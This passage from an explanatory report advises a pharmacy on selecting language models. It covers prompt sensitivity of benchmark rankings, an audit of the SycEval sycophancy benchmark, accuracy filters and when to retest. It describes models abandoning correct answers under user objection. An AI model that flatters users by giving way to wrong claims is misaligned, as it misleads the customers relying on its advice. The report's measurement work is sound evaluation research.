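The paper does not count how often rankings change, but readers can do so from its published scores. Of the 78 pairs of models, 11 swapped places under at least one prompt, and in each of these pairs the models' mean scores were less than four points apart. Seed-1.6 had the highest mean score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it under two of the ten prompts. A buyer can therefore largely ignore variation between prompts when the gap between two models is wide.

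For agents and high-stakes uses, Song and colleagues recommend choosing for low fluctuation first and a high score second. This rule can select the less accurate model. Qwen3-32B was rated AAA and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was rated BBB, but Flash-Lite's worst overall score under any prompt (63.3%) was higher than Qwen3-32B's best (61.0%), so choosing by worst-case accuracy would have favoured Flash-Lite.

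An average over three tests can also hide large changes. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest average fluctuation, yet its TruthfulQA score ranged from 66% to 75%. Flash-Lite scored 71% to 77% on MMLU-Pro under eight prompts but 51% and 45% under the other two. A buyer would have to read Flash-Lite's answers to learn whether the model reasoned worse under those two prompts or used a format the scoring program could not parse.

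Song and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, so some of the fluctuation may be random noise. Their scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions per test. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each of 60 questions right out of 300, and always gave the same answers to the rest, its score would vary by about 1.3 points between identical runs, roughly the 1.30 limit for an AAA grade.

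The main limitation for the pharmacy is that these prompts vary the operator's instructions but never describe the user. An AAA model may keep its score when the pharmacy edits the system prompt but still give different advice to a nurse and a teacher.

### Why a sycophancy score may not transfer

Scores from tests that involve the user can depend on small details of the prompts. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often models change their answers when a user objects. The paper reports more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than after it, and attributes the difference to timing.

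Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and found a second difference between the two sets of prompts. At the two weakest of the four levels of objection, the early version named an alternative answer, while the late version only said that the model was wrong. They wrote late objections that also named an answer and tested them in five combinations of model and task. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of the five combinations, the opposite of the original finding.

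The position of a formatting instruction also affected how often models gave way to a user's objection. Gupta and colleagues moved the request for a single-letter answer from the objection to the original question. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19 points more often after the move, and Qwen3-4B about 8 points less often. The wording of the request also changed slightly. The result for Qwen3-4B was not significant on its own, but the difference between the models was (*p* = 0.006). In a free-text test that kept the wording of the moved sentence identical, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 5 points less often after the move, and Qwen3-4B did not change.

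All the audited models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be weaker in leading commercial models. But if a template detail can shift two models' results in opposite directions, a public ranking may not hold for a product with different prompts. Before relying on a score, the pharmacy should compare the benchmark's prompts with what its customers write. It should also look for separate figures on how often a model abandons correct answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. In the free-text test with Llama, moving the instruction cut the rate of abandoned correct answers from 54.7% to 42.8% but barely affected the rate of corrected wrong answers.

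### Using accuracy and size as a first filter

Testing every model on the market would be too expensive, and accuracy is a reasonable way to shorten the list. A model that often gives wrong answers without user context is a poor choice however stable it is. In some comparisons across developers, such as Akpinar and colleagues' tests of user profiles, more accurate models also tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between mean score and stability is about 0.66, or about 0.89 without Flash-Lite, which had the fourth-highest mean score but the greatest fluctuation. A shortlist based on accuracy can therefore still include an unstable model.

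High accuracy limits flips only if the model stays accurate when user context is added, so the filter should use accuracy in the relevant field and leave a generous margin. Kotawala found that 12,032 questions were too few to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an MMLU-Pro top ten, so a buyer who keeps only the top-ranked model may be choosing it because of noise in the scores.

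Testing the highest scorer first helps to show how far below it a rival can score on bare questions and still be worth testing. If the highest scorer is X and 30% of queries will carry the wrong belief, its average falls 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points below its bare-question score, to 86.4%. A rival that scores below 86.4% on bare questions cannot match this average unless the framing improves its accuracy. If the pharmacy cares most about worst-framing accuracy, the margin is wider, and any model that scores above 78% on bare questions remains a candidate.

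Size is most useful for choosing between models in the same family and at the small end of the range. If the pharmacy wants a model that runs on its own computers, and two sizes from the same family fit, it could start with the larger one, since most of the gains in resisting wrong opinions came below 10 billion parameters. Among large models from different developers, size is a poor reason to exclude one. A shortlist of models from two or three developers is more useful than several sizes from one, because models often differ more between families than within them.

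### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model in one set-up. The pharmacy should repeat the test when:

- the provider updates the model, even under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025;
- the product gains memory or starts to store different details about customers;
- someone changes the system prompt, the answer format or the temperature;
- the model moves to another provider or runs at a different numerical precision;
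- the product reaches a new group of customers, such as parents asking about children's medicines.

Adding memory can change which model is best, as it did in the study by Jain and colleagues, so every model on the shortlist needs to be tested with memory enabled.

After a minor update, a shorter test can check for a serious failure. About 110 questions are enough to detect a rise in the loss rate from 4% to 15%, while detecting a rise to 8% takes the full 550 if the samples are independent. If the pharmacy saves its prompts and answers, it can pair the old and new results and detect smaller changes with the same number of questions. It should keep the questions private so that developers can't train later models on them.
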